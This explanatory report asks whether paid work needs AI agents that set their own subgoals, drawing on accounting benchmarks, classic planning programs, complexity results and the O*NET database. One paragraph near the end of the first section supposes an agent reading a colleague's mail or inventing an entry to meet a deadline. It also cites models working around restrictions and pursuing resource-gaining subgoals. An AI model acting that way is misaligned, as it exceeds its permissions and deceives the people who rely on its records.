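# Does paid work require AI that sets its own subgoals, or only AI that has mastered a finite set of task types?

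## What does the question ask?

AI agents are computer systems that carry out a job in several steps, using tools such as a spreadsheet program or an email account and responding to what happens along the way. Most current agents run on large language models, and developers train them for office work by having them practise on a great many sample jobs. Researchers disagree about how much work this training can prepare agents to do. Some think most economically valuable work falls into a finite set of types, each of which an AI can learn through training. Others think unforeseen obstacles keep coming up in useful work, so a useful AI must be able to set its own intermediate goals.

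### An ordinary month and an odd one

An accountant who closes a company's books at the end of each month prepares the records so that the company can report what it earned, spent and owes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that 42 accounting experts helped write, divides this work into four categories: reconciling accounts (comparing two sources and explaining the differences), entering transactions, comparing results with the budget, and drawing up schedules of costs that the company has incurred but not yet been billed for. In an ordinary month, the accountant knows all of these steps before starting.

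Now suppose that a supplier has merged with a rival. The merged firm's statement uses new invoice numbers, includes a credit that nobody in the office recognises, and shows a total that differs noticeably from the company's own. The office manual doesn't cover this, so the accountant has to decide what to find out, whom to ask, and in what order. For example, the accountant might ask the purchasing manager or the merged firm's billing office which of the two old firms granted the credit, and for what. The order matters because there is little point in disputing an invoice before the warehouse has confirmed which goods came in.

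Reconciling the supplier's account is a *task*, a piece of work with a recognisable result. A *task family* is a set of tasks that one learned procedure can handle because they differ only in their details. The accounting benchmark *FinBalance* (2026) is close to a pure example. It generates the period-end papers of invented businesses, including contracts, invoices, irrelevant documents and planted inconsistencies. Every case has a determinate answer because the accounting policies stay fixed.

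A *subgoal* is an intermediate result that someone pursues because it helps to reach a further goal. In the odd month, getting a table that matches old invoice numbers to new ones is a subgoal. Ordinary months also have subgoals, such as obtaining the bank statement, but the checklist supplies them. The dispute is therefore about where subgoals come from. *Instrumental reasoning* means choosing actions or subgoals for their expected effect on a further goal. Whoever wrote the checklist did much of this reasoning in advance, so the person following it needs to do little.

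Much of the theoretical argument depends on the idea of *general-purpose search*. In the LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) describes it as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. The process can also work on its own subproblems. Given "close the books", it might return a plan with an unsolved step, "settle the disputed credit", and then take that step as its next goal. The definition covers only planning, not gathering information or carrying out the plan. The process does not have to solve every conceivable problem, or list whole plans and pick the best. In the essay's example, a person planning a trip to the shops starts from the tightest constraint, a full calendar, and chooses the shop later. The accountant might likewise start with the one colleague who can confirm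 the deliveries, who goes on leave on Thursday.

### How an agent learns a job

Developers train the model inside an agent in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of documents, including accounting textbooks and many descriptions of people making plans. The second stage, *reinforcement learning*, makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score.

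Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, explain how AI models are trained in simulated workplaces called *training environments*. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with some company's data in it. The developer adds an instruction, such as "create a table of revenue by region", and a grader, which may be a short program or a second model with a marking scheme. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that scored higher. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing under common training methods, because these methods compare better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

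A practice version of the odd month would need simulated colleagues who answer email, a simulated billing clerk at the merged supplier, and a grader that can tell a proper settlement from one that only looks proper. Developers could build that, but the two sides disagree in large part about whether they would have to build another for each new kind of surprise. Graders also often check only the result, so a model that has learned a routine for supplier mergers can earn the same score as one that works out a plan on the spot. Developers therefore can't tell from the score alone which kind of model the training has produced.

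### Three views of the work

On the *fixed-list view*, valuable work falls into a finite set of task families, and developers can train an AI on them one by one. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defended a version of this view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argued that even if research on algorithms stalled, current methods would be enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. Bricken added that this would hold even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", and Douglas agreed because the cost is trivial compared with the salaries at stake. Neither thought that progress had stalled. Firms that build training environments share the ambition and have an obvious interest in it. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, one such builder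 describes the remaining barrier as covering all the apps and tasks in the economy, and reports 2.5 million hours of expert labour towards that goal in a single quarter.

A list of this kind already exists for the monthly close. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists specialised agents, including one that calculates accruals, one that clears open items in the ledger, and one that resolves mismatches between goods received and invoices. Another analyses inconsistencies that users run into and proposes resolutions "wherever possible". An unusual month would probably go to that agent, so the fixed-list view holds only if "wherever possible" means nearly always.

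Someone who thinks a finite list of task types is enough has a good reply to the merger example. Suppliers merge all the time, so a case that surprises one office is routine across an economy, and developers can add "reconcile an account after a merger" to the list. The reply works as long as the new entry is a real family of tasks, with one procedure behind it. If "deal with whatever comes up" counted as an entry, the view could never be wrong. Evidence against the view would be an AI that had mastered every family on a long, carefully made list but kept failing in real offices on cases outside it, with new families turning up about as fast as developers could add them.

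On the *recombination view*, jobs keep changing but don't keep demanding new abilities. A finite set of skills is enough if the worker can combine them in new ways. Our accountant already knows how to read a contract, match two lists, write a polite email and post a correcting entry; only the sequence is new. The AllSpark team built training material along these lines in *Skill2Env* (2026). They combined some 3,000 published skills, which are packages of instructions for a class of tasks, with an initial stock of 100 reusable kinds of difficulty, such as evidence scattered over several files or later steps that depend on earlier results. For example, a document-processing skill became a reconciliation task with conflicting evidence. After a model was trained on 1,500 successful runs through these environments, its average score on seven other agent benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0. This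 gain is consistent with the recombination view, but the runs came from another model acting as teacher, and the student may have improved simply by copying it.

Evidence against recombination could come from an agent that performs each component skill reliably by itself but fails when the order is unfamiliar. It could also come from work that no arrangement of known skills could have accomplished. Supporters of the *open-ended view* expect to find such work, because they hold that valuable work needs subgoals that no set of known skills or procedures supplies. johnswentworth's essay gives the example of a man whose job, over a couple of years, included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, answering neighbours' complaints about a party, and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, argued that agents often face situations for which they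 could not have memorised even a nearly correct response.

Douglas and Bricken's interviewer sided with their opponents in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argues that a worker's tasks differ from day to day, so no predefined set of skills can automate even a single job. His example is a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. When this came up at a dinner, an AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do it. The interviewer agrees, but says that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will pay for a training run for every such detail of every job. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of skills, but it supports the need for AI that sets its own subgoals less than it seems to. Recognizing a macrophage is a new skill that the biologist can use without setting a new subgoal.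 The example requires a worker who learns quickly, but that worker might still plan very little.

It would be strong evidence against the open-ended view if an AI with a known set of procedures, and no planning beyond them, did a whole job for a long time, including unusual months, without human intervention. Detailed records of human work could be similarly strong evidence if they showed that apparent improvisations were regularly familiar routines. A person may hold different views about different jobs, such as the fixed-list view of payroll and the open-ended view of founding a company.

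### What the work requires, what AI can do, what training must add

All three views are claims about work, so one could in principle test them by observing accountants, without testing any AI. What current AI can do is a separate question, and test scores measure it only for the tasks tested. When Benchek and colleagues published their accounting test in July 2026, the best model met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria, and 58 per cent of the 160 tasks were not fully solved by any model in any run. Mercor, the company behind the test, now reports a top score of 71.5 per cent on its leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, but the set now has 100 tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

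The failures don't prove that accounting needs invented subgoals, because the tasks belong to the four familiar categories of the close and Benchek and colleagues kept the ones that were hard for earlier leading models. They also left out every task that requires a human in the loop. They acknowledge that this removes something staff accountants do constantly, which is deciding when to ask a question, and the accountant in the odd month does little besides that. A perfect score therefore wouldn't settle the dispute either.

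A single failure can be hard to classify. In one task, a law firm's ledger and its accounting software both showed a balance of zero for costs advanced to clients. Because the two matched, the model concluded that the balance needed no adjustment. It missed $23,500 of fees that the firm had booked as an expense but that belonged in that account. One can equally call this a skipped step in a known procedure or a failure to form the subgoal of finding out why the account was empty.

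Whether an AI could learn a task is also a different question from whether it can do the task now. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model rate all 17,951 job tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, for how feasible it would be to build an environment in which an AI could learn them. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks ranked tenth of 894 occupations, scoring 62 out of 100. Railroad conductors score high on this index because a simulator can check the outcomes of their work, but low on older measures of exposure to language models because the work involves little text. Of the eight properties that make up the index, tasks scored worst on variability and on the depth of the chain of decisions, the two most relevant to this report's question.

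Even if we knew what the work requires, we would not know what training has to teach. If accountants do need to invent subgoals, models may already have learned much of that ability by imitating text, or a human supervisor may supply the subgoals and leave the rest to the machine. Training on a long list of tasks may also produce a general planner, whether or not the work demands one. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a later essay by the same podcaster, says the AI laboratories are mainly betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving, and calls it an open empirical question whether it will. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect training that broad to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, whereas training on a few narrow environments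 produces brittle ones. But they doubt that their own proposal, having models rebuild existing software from a specification, would produce the open-ended abilities of people. Buying thousands of environments therefore does not commit a laboratory to the fixed-list view, since it may hope that training on them will produce general ability.

### What depends on the answer

If the fixed-list view is right, forecasting automation is largely a matter of adding up the cost of practice tasks. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees' estimates were between $200 and $2,000 per practice task. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink classified about 10,600 O*NET tasks as not requiring a body. A thousand practice tasks for each, at $2,000 apiece, would cost about $21 billion. Computing would slightly more than double that total, using an estimate of $2,400 per practice task that Barber and Denain cite. Knowledge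 workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so on these rough figures money is no obstacle, and the forecast depends on whether the list is complete. If every firm needs its own entries, and new ones each month, the total cost will keep growing.

The forecasts differ accordingly. In 2025, Douglas thought AI that could step into a white-collar job was very likely within two years and nearly certain within five. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* puts AI that learns as people do a decade or two away. The Carnegie Endowment sorts the main positions on AI and jobs into three groups and finds a similar gap between two of them. "The alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, while "the patient" expect a gradual mixture of replacement and assistance. The difference matters to the accountant because a company whose agent can manage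 eleven months in twelve still needs someone for the twelfth.

The answer matters for AI safety because it affects what kind of reasoning developers must build into their systems in order to sell them. If an agent follows a set procedure for closing the books, its overseers can check each step against that procedure. An agent that chooses its own means may choose ones that nobody wanted. If it is told to finish by Friday and can't get an answer from purchasing, it might read the purchasing manager's mail or invent the missing entry. Current systems already show milder behaviour of this sort. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude sometimes worked around restrictions while doing its tasks. The larger worry is that agents might pursue convergent subgoals, such as gaining access or resources, which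 help with many different goals. General-purpose search might also have a safety advantage. Because it accepts a wide range of goals, johnswentworth suggests that developers who could locate the search process inside a trained model might be able to set it to pursue the goal they intended.

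## Can a fixed set of methods handle tasks nobody foresaw?

A machine can construct a subgoal by comparing the present situation with its goal, or it can look one up in a store of procedures written or trained beforehand. AI researchers built programs of both kinds decades before language models, and the programs were simple enough that they could prove what a finite store of procedures does and doesn't allow.

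### Constructing a subgoal

The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957, constructed its subgoals by *means-ends analysis*. It found a difference between its current state and its goal, then picked an action that reduces differences of that kind. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, illustrate the method with school algebra. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program compares the equation with its goal, an equation with X alone on the left and no X on the right. The right side contains CX, so the program subtracts CX from both sides. It then subtracts B and divides by A − C. The program chooses each step based on the remaining difference, so nobody has to supply the sequence of steps.

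Many actions can't be taken straight away, and this is where subgoals come in. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference, and to apply an operator, which is the program's term for an action. Suppose such a program had to reconcile the merged supplier's account, with its new invoice numbers and unexplained credit. It might proceed like this:

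1. *Transform the ledger into one that agrees with the statement.* The program compares the two documents and finds invoices on each side that have no partner on the other.
2. *Reduce that difference.* A "table of connections" lists the operators that may help with each kind of difference. Here it lists "match by invoice number".
3. *Apply the matching operator.* This works only if both documents use the same numbers, and they don't, so the program has a second difference to reduce.
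4. *Reduce the second difference.* The table lists "translate the numbers", which requires a list that pairs old numbers with new ones. The office has no such list. For missing documents, the table lists "ask whoever issued it".
5. *Apply the asking operator.* Nothing stands in the way, so the program emails the merged firm's billing office.

When the list arrives, the program works back up through its goals by translating the numbers, matching the invoices, and comparing the ledger with the statement again. The credit is still unexplained, so explaining it becomes the next goal. No checklist contained the subgoal of getting a list of paired numbers. The program reached it by making an unsolved step its next goal, a method also central to johnswentworth's account of general-purpose search.

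However, somebody had to write the table of connections. According to Newell's guide, the core of the program contained no facts about any subject. Each class of tasks needed its own package of operators, differences and connections, on the assumption that tasks fall into large classes and that tasks within a class require the same knowledge. This version had two complete packages, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The General Problem Solver was therefore closer to the fixed-list view than its name suggests, although it could work on unlisted problems within each class.

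Differences can also be a poor guide. UT Austin's course page *Problems with GPS* points out that knowing the goal is checkmate doesn't help a chess player choose an opening, and that achieving a subgoal may undo a higher goal. The accountant can remove the difference between two totals most quickly by posting an entry for that amount, but this leaves the books wrong.

Soar, a later program by Newell and two colleagues, applied the idea to every decision. *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) describes a design in which the program can set up a subgoal for any decision that its immediate knowledge doesn't settle. John Laird called this *universal subgoaling*. The manual for Soar lists three situations, called impasses, in which the program gets stuck. It may have no action to propose, as when an accountant looks at the strange credit and nothing comes to mind. It may have several actions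 and no grounds for choosing between them, such as whether to write first to purchasing or to the billing office. Or it may have chosen an action without knowing how to carry it out, such as disputing an invoice through a website the merged firm has just introduced. Each impasse creates a subgoal of resolving it, and work on that subgoal can run into another impasse.

In Soar, a routine procedure is a search in which the program's rules select the right action at every step. The ordinary month and the odd month would therefore run on the same machinery, with more impasses in the odd one. Simon (1973) had already argued that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that there is no reason to think the ill-structured ones need new kinds of problem-solving process. Soar also adds to its own list of procedures. When it resolves an impasse, a mechanism called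 chunking stores the result as a new rule, so the second supplier merger may cause no impasse.

Laird and colleagues got Soar to do about a quarter of the work of R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Soar could set subgoals for any task, but it still needed knowledge to reach them. The 1987 report lists deliberate planning, acquiring new tasks and interacting with an outside environment among the parts still missing, and an accountant needs all three in an unusual month.

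### Looking a subgoal up

Most practical planning programs of the 1970s and 1980s took their subgoals from a library. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, gave a formal account of this approach, called *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning. Some tasks are primitive, meaning the agent can carry them out directly. For each of the others, the library holds one or more *methods*. A method is a set of smaller tasks that together accomplish the larger one, with constraints such as which must come first. To plan, the program repeatedly replaces a non-primitive task with the contents of one of its methods, a step called *decomposition*, until only primitive tasks remain. Then it looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints. For example, "travel to New York" might become "fly", which then becomes making a reservation, getting to the airport, buying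 a ticket and boarding.

Such a planner can produce only plans that its methods allow. Erol and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to be in New York but has no driving licence. A planner that accepts any sequence of actions leading to the goal might have the agent learn to drive. If the user finds that unacceptable, the method for driving can require that the agent already has a licence, so the planner never proposes lessons. This lets an employer rule out means it doesn't want, but it also rules out good ideas that whoever wrote the library didn't think of.

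Reinforcement learning has a similar device, called an *option*, that an agent can learn through practice. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three parts. The initiation set contains the situations in which the agent may start the option. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation while the option runs, and the termination condition gives the probability of stopping in each situation. An option for matching two lists might be available whenever both lists are open and share a numbering system. Its policy would compare them line by line, and it would stop when every line had been matched or flagged. A method specifies which smaller tasks to do, whereas an option also contains the behaviour itself, including how to respond to what happens on the way. When one option ends, the agent chooses another, so it can build longer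 plans from a stock of options.

### Three methods, eighteen million plans

Now let the accountant work from a library. Suppose the office manual has only three methods for the task "settle an item":

- *Correct:* post a correcting entry, supported by a document.
- *Query:* open a query with somebody, settle the item that the answer raises, and close the query.
- *Split:* divide the item in two, settle the first part, and settle the second.

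The second and third methods each include their own task as a step, so the methods can call one another to any depth. In the odd month, the accountant splits the disagreement into two parts, the invoice numbers and the credit. The accountant queries the billing office about the numbers and gets the list of pairs and a correction. The accountant then asks purchasing about the credit and learns that it was for returned goods, which raises the question of whether the warehouse ever sent them. The accountant opens a second query, this one with the warehouse, posts the correction when the answer comes, and closes both queries. This plan uses the three methods six times in all, and it works even if whoever wrote the manual never thought about mergers.

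There are 21 different plans that use the methods exactly six times. With ten uses there are 835, and with twenty there are 18,199,284, even if we ignore whom the accountant asks and what the entries contain. Plans have no maximum length, so the total is infinite.

An accountant's tasks could differ every day and still require only the same three methods. This weakens Dwarkesh Patel's argument against fixed lists, which is that a worker's tasks differ from day to day. Variety counts against a fixed list only when it includes cases the methods can't handle.

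### The credit that nobody can explain

Suppose instead that the purchasing manager who agreed to the credit has retired, and that the merged firm has lost the old supplier's records. *Query* gets no useful answer, *Correct* requires a document that isn't available, and *Split* turns one unexplained credit into two. A planner with only these methods may report failure or keep splitting forever.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrate a small version of this problem. They gave an agent a map of four rooms and eight options, each of which takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. When the goal was at an exit, the agent had a best route from every square after two rounds of calculation. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the agent could never completely solve the task by planning with these options alone, because every option led to an exit. Adding the four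 elementary moves (up, down, left and right) solved the problem, and the options still sped up planning between rooms. Sutton and colleagues also note that an agent can ultimately do just as well without these stored skills, using elementary moves alone, though planning takes longer.

An office agent's basic actions are keystrokes, clicks and messages, and some sequence of them would accomplish almost anything an accountant does at a desk. In the case of the credit, suppose the work takes six steps: get the old contract from the legal department's archive, find a clause promising a yearly rebate, add up last year's purchases, calculate the rebate, check that it equals the credit, and ask the finance director to accept the calculation in place of the missing document. No method in the manual combines these steps, though each one is ordinary.

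With b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. If the accountant could do ten things at each of six steps, there would be 10^6, or a million, sequences. A program that checked one per second would need more than eleven days to check them all. Doubling the choices per step to twenty would increase that to about two years, while doubling the number of steps to twelve instead would increase it to over 31,000 years.

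Knowledge helps by reducing b. If only two actions look sensible at each step, there are 64 sequences to check. In the algebra example there was only one, so the search never branched. Newell and Simon report that the chess programs of their day sometimes searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred, because they considered only promising moves. They concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. A system that knows enough goes straight to its goal, but it may have to search widely when its knowledge runs out.

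An accountant who notices that the credit is exactly 2 per cent of last year's purchases will think of a rebate and skip most of the million sequences. This takes general knowledge of how contracts work, which isn't in the manual but which a language model may well have learned from its training text. So constructing a subgoal also depends on stored knowledge, but knowledge of how things in the world are connected is useful in far more situations than a list of next steps.

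### What the complexity results mean

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives strong reason to doubt that a cleverer program could avoid the explosion in every case. STRIPS is a notation for planning problems in which each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which make facts true or false. In the propositional version, a finite list of yes-or-no facts describes the whole situation. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can decide the question with a modest amount of memory, but the question is as hard as any that can be decided that way. Computer scientists generally assume that no fast method exists for all such problems.

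The proof shows why the memory can stay small while the time does not. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different situations. If a plan exists, the shortest one has fewer steps than that, because cutting out the loop shortens any plan that returns to an earlier situation. To check whether a plan of a given length connects two situations, a program can try every situation as the halfway point and check each half the same way. It only has to remember about twenty halfway points at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

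The problem stays this hard even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is at least as hard as the problems called NP-complete, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still describes its exact difficulty as unknown. Some special cases are easy. In a slightly modified version of the classic block-stacking puzzle, for example, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Bylander speculated that research on general planning would turn into the study of many special-purpose problems, each with its own technique, which resembles the fixed-list view.

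Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, though, and doesn't show that accounting is hard. He cites his own work in which most problems drawn from certain distributions could be solved efficiently. The theorem also applies to any planner, including people, who still manage to plan. Office work is harder in one respect than the problems the theorem covers, because the theorem assumes that the planner knows all the relevant facts at the start and exactly what each action will do. The accountant can't know what the old contract says before reading it.

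Erol and colleagues proved that for unrestricted hierarchical task networks, whether a plan exists is undecidable. A program can find a plan whenever there is one, but no program can always recognise that there is none. This holds even when each method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order, as long as the steps of separate tasks can interleave. In a STRIPS problem one can discard any plan that visits the same situation twice, but this doesn't work with methods, because a task such as a round trip ends where it began, and a plan may have to pass through the same situation many times.

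The guarantee holds again if the planner finishes each task before starting the next, or if no method can lead back to its own task, as when a factory makes components and then assembles them. But the second restriction would rule out *Query* and *Split*, so the manual would no longer have unlimited range.

Erol and colleagues also proved that hierarchical planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS, which means that methods can describe sets of plans that no STRIPS problem can. For example, *Query* makes the accountant close queries in the reverse of the order in which they were opened, however many are open. A STRIPS problem with five yes-or-no facts has only 32 situations, so it can't keep track of more than 31 open queries, and any larger finite set of facts has a limit too. This added expressiveness doesn't help with the unexplained credit, because it affects which plans a library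 can specify, not which obstacles its author has covered.

The same paper shows how to turn any STRIPS problem into a library of methods. The library has a single task, "carry on", with one method for each action, which takes that action and then repeats the task. A last method lets the planner stop. This library is finite, and it permits every possible sequence of actions, including the six steps that explain the credit. But it doesn't help the planner choose among them, so the planner must again search a million sequences.

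A finite stock of methods therefore doesn't imply a finite range of behaviour, and the size of the list can't settle the dispute. The three views disagree about obstacles that no useful method covers. On the fixed-list view, the office adds "trace a credit to its contract" to the manual, and such additions become rare as the manual grows. On the recombination view, the addition is unnecessary because all six steps were familiar, but finding their order still takes some search. On the open-ended view, the next obstacle will need another subgoal that isn't in the manual, and may also need a step nobody in the office has taken before.

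## Can all paid work be written down as a list of tasks?

The accountant's three-method manual was a toy example, but real lists of work exist. One of the best known is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. If the fixed-list view is right, such a database should cover nearly everything employers pay for, given enough corrections.

### One occupation at five levels

The O*NET database holds data on 923 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). For 912 of these, workers in the occupation or experts on it have supplied information such as how important each task is. The database also contains 18,838 task statements, most of them a single line long. Each statement belongs to only one occupation, according to the database's *Task Statements* page, so the database lists a shared task separately for each occupation.

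This makes jobs hard to compare. The government's older *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* drew the same complaint, according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010): its descriptions offered no common language for different jobs. O*NET therefore has three further levels of activities that occupations share, and the file *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* links them. Each of 2,087 detailed activities belongs to one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to one of 41 general activities. Here is one line through all the levels for a bookkeeping clerk:

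| Level | Entries in the database | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 923 | Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks |
| Task | 18,838 | Reconcile records of bank transactions |
| Detailed activity | 2,087 | Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions |
| Intermediate activity | about 330 | Reconcile financial data |
| General activity | 41 | Processing information |

O*NET's entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks. Thirteen are core, which means that at least 67 per cent of respondents consider them relevant and that their average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Preparing payroll is not core, although its importance score of 93 out of 100 is higher than that of every core task but one. Fewer than 67 per cent of respondents must therefore consider it relevant, so many clerks never prepare payroll. Each employer chooses from the 28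 tasks, and probably no single clerk does them all.

The database contains 18,838 task families if each task counts as one, but this counts the same work again for each occupation that does it. Counting detailed activities instead gives 2,087, which is closer to what a developer might want. For example, Singulariki's *Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions*, a page of an unofficial guide to the database, lists 13 tasks from eight occupations under that activity, and one learned procedure could plausibly handle most of them.

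This stops being plausible one level up. Singulariki's *Reconcile financial data* shows that the intermediate activity also includes preparing cash for deposit, and learning to match ledgers doesn't teach an AI to count banknotes. Researchers use this level because it suits comparisons. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts people's use of ChatGPT for work into 165 intermediate activities across nearly 100 countries, but 165 isn't the number of things an AI has to learn.

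The 41 entries at the top level of the government's list cover all work because some of them name abilities that any work might need, such as "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". Another entry, "Organizing, Planning, and Prioritizing Work", includes developing specific goals and plans, so setting subgoals is itself on the list. That entry's importance score for bookkeeping clerks is 68, the same as for processing information. An AI that had really mastered it would be a general planner, so the short list at the top level doesn't support the fixed-list view.

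### What one line can hide

The odd month with the merged supplier falls under a single task statement in the database: "Reconcile or note and report discrepancies found in records." The same statement covers both the credit that nobody could explain and a mistyped digit. Another one-line statement for the same occupation is about matching order forms with invoices, which is close to being one procedure, whereas the statement about discrepancies specifies a result but not how to reach it.

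The words "or note and report" also matter, because they allow a clerk to finish the task by passing the problem on. The clerk's work may well be a closed list, since one procedure covers every discrepancy the clerk can't settle, which is to describe it and report it to someone more senior. That person must still find out where the credit came from. So the fixed-list view could be true of one occupation because another handles the unexpected problems, and an AI that did the clerk's job exactly as written could leave the finance director with more discrepancies to investigate than before.

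To find out whether the cases under an entry form one task family, an investigator would have to train a person or an AI on some of those cases and test how well they handled others. The wording of the entry isn't enough to tell, and neither is a good benchmark score, because a benchmark contains only the cases its makers thought of.

### A list for AI research

Research is hard to write down as a list of tasks because its purpose is to find out things nobody knows yet. Epoch AI nevertheless tried to write such a list for AI research in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). Its researchers began with the government's entry for computer and information research scientists, which lists 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As the researchers point out, that describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

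Their own list has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the cycle of research. For instance, the category for running things divides into monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the finished product stable for its users. They rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks under close human direction, and a 5 means it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. They hope forecasters can track the share of tasks automated over time, not only whatever is easiest to measure.

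They split a task when they thought AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also split more finely where the work takes "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. This is sensible for forecasting, but it makes the length of the list depend on guesses about AI. They would have to split an entry if AI turned out to be good at half of it and bad at the other half.

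More detailed entries can also be as open-ended as the one about discrepancies. For example, monitoring a training run includes catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back to normal. The cause might be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data, or an error that nobody in the company has seen before. An engineer who knows the usual causes can follow a procedure on most days, but the list doesn't show how often no procedure applies.

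Epoch AI doesn't claim that the list is complete. Its researchers ask readers for missing tasks, and they expect new ones to appear and some to disappear, since AI systems that communicate in other ways might never need to write a memo of key takeaways. More seriously, they warn that future AI could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and then a list based on today's workflow would miss what mattered. The list does show that people can describe a research job in some detail, and many of its tasks, such as writing code for experiments, recur from project to project. That is what the recombination view would predict. On the open-ended view, the tasks that matter are the few that call for taste, and a rating for the whole list could rise for years while AI got no better at those.

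### What "routine" meant in 2003

Economists distinguished listable from unlistable work long before language models existed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if people didn't understand the rules well enough to program them. They classed record-keeping and repetitive assembly as routine, and forming hypotheses, legal writing, managing people and driving a truck as non-routine. Driving was non-routine because no programmer of the time could write down how people steer a car through city traffic, even though most adults can do it.

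Their model is small enough to give whole. Let R be the routine work that people do, C the routine work that computers do, and H the non-routine work, which only people can do. Output is then

(R + C)^(1−β) × H^β,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight of non-routine work. Because R and C simply add up, a computer can replace a routine worker one for one, and the routine wage can't stay above the price of computing. H multiplies the rest, so cheap computers make non-routine workers more valuable. If β is one half and the amount of routine work for each unit of non-routine work rises fourfold, the routine wage halves and the non-routine wage doubles.

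Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the idea on American data from 1960 to 1998, using ratings of occupations from the old *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Computerisation was associated with a decline in routine work, both manual and cognitive, and a rise in non-routine cognitive work, even within the same industry, occupation or level of education. They calculated that their model could explain about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

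Autor, Levy and Murnane's findings have held up better than their assumption that somebody must state the rules before a machine can follow them. Language models learn rules from examples without anyone stating them, and machines now drive taxis through city traffic and draft legal briefs. Which tasks count as routine therefore depends on the machine, and the 2003 list applies to machines that people program by hand.

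Non-routine work therefore need not be open-ended. Reading the handwriting on a cheque was non-routine in 2003 because nobody could explain how people do it, but it is a single task family that requires one skill and no planning. A supporter of the fixed-list view can say that much non-routine work was always like this and could be automated once machines could learn from examples. Managing people and forming hypotheses may instead be hard to program because each case calls for a new plan, in which case there is no hidden rule to learn from examples. The 2003 definition puts reading cheques and forming hypotheses in the same category, so evidence that AI is taking over non-routine work doesn't by itself count against the open-ended view.

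### Does the list stay closed?

Even a complete list of tasks might not stay complete. The government's list, O*NET, keeps growing. The notice for release 25.1 records 62 added occupations, and the August 2026 release has updates to emerging tasks for 49 occupations. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that an earlier release added tasks involving drones for 55 occupations at once. But counting entries can overstate how much new there is to learn. Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so one new machine led to entries for 55 of them, and someone who could fly a drone and already knew the trade might need to learn little else.

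The best-known measurement of new work comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024), which compares successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. The bureau's coders use the index to classify the jobs people report on the census form. It is revised for each census, and the current version has some 30,000 titles. The comparison showed which titles were new in each decade, such as mental-health counsellor, conference planner and wind turbine technician. *New Frontiers* estimates that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

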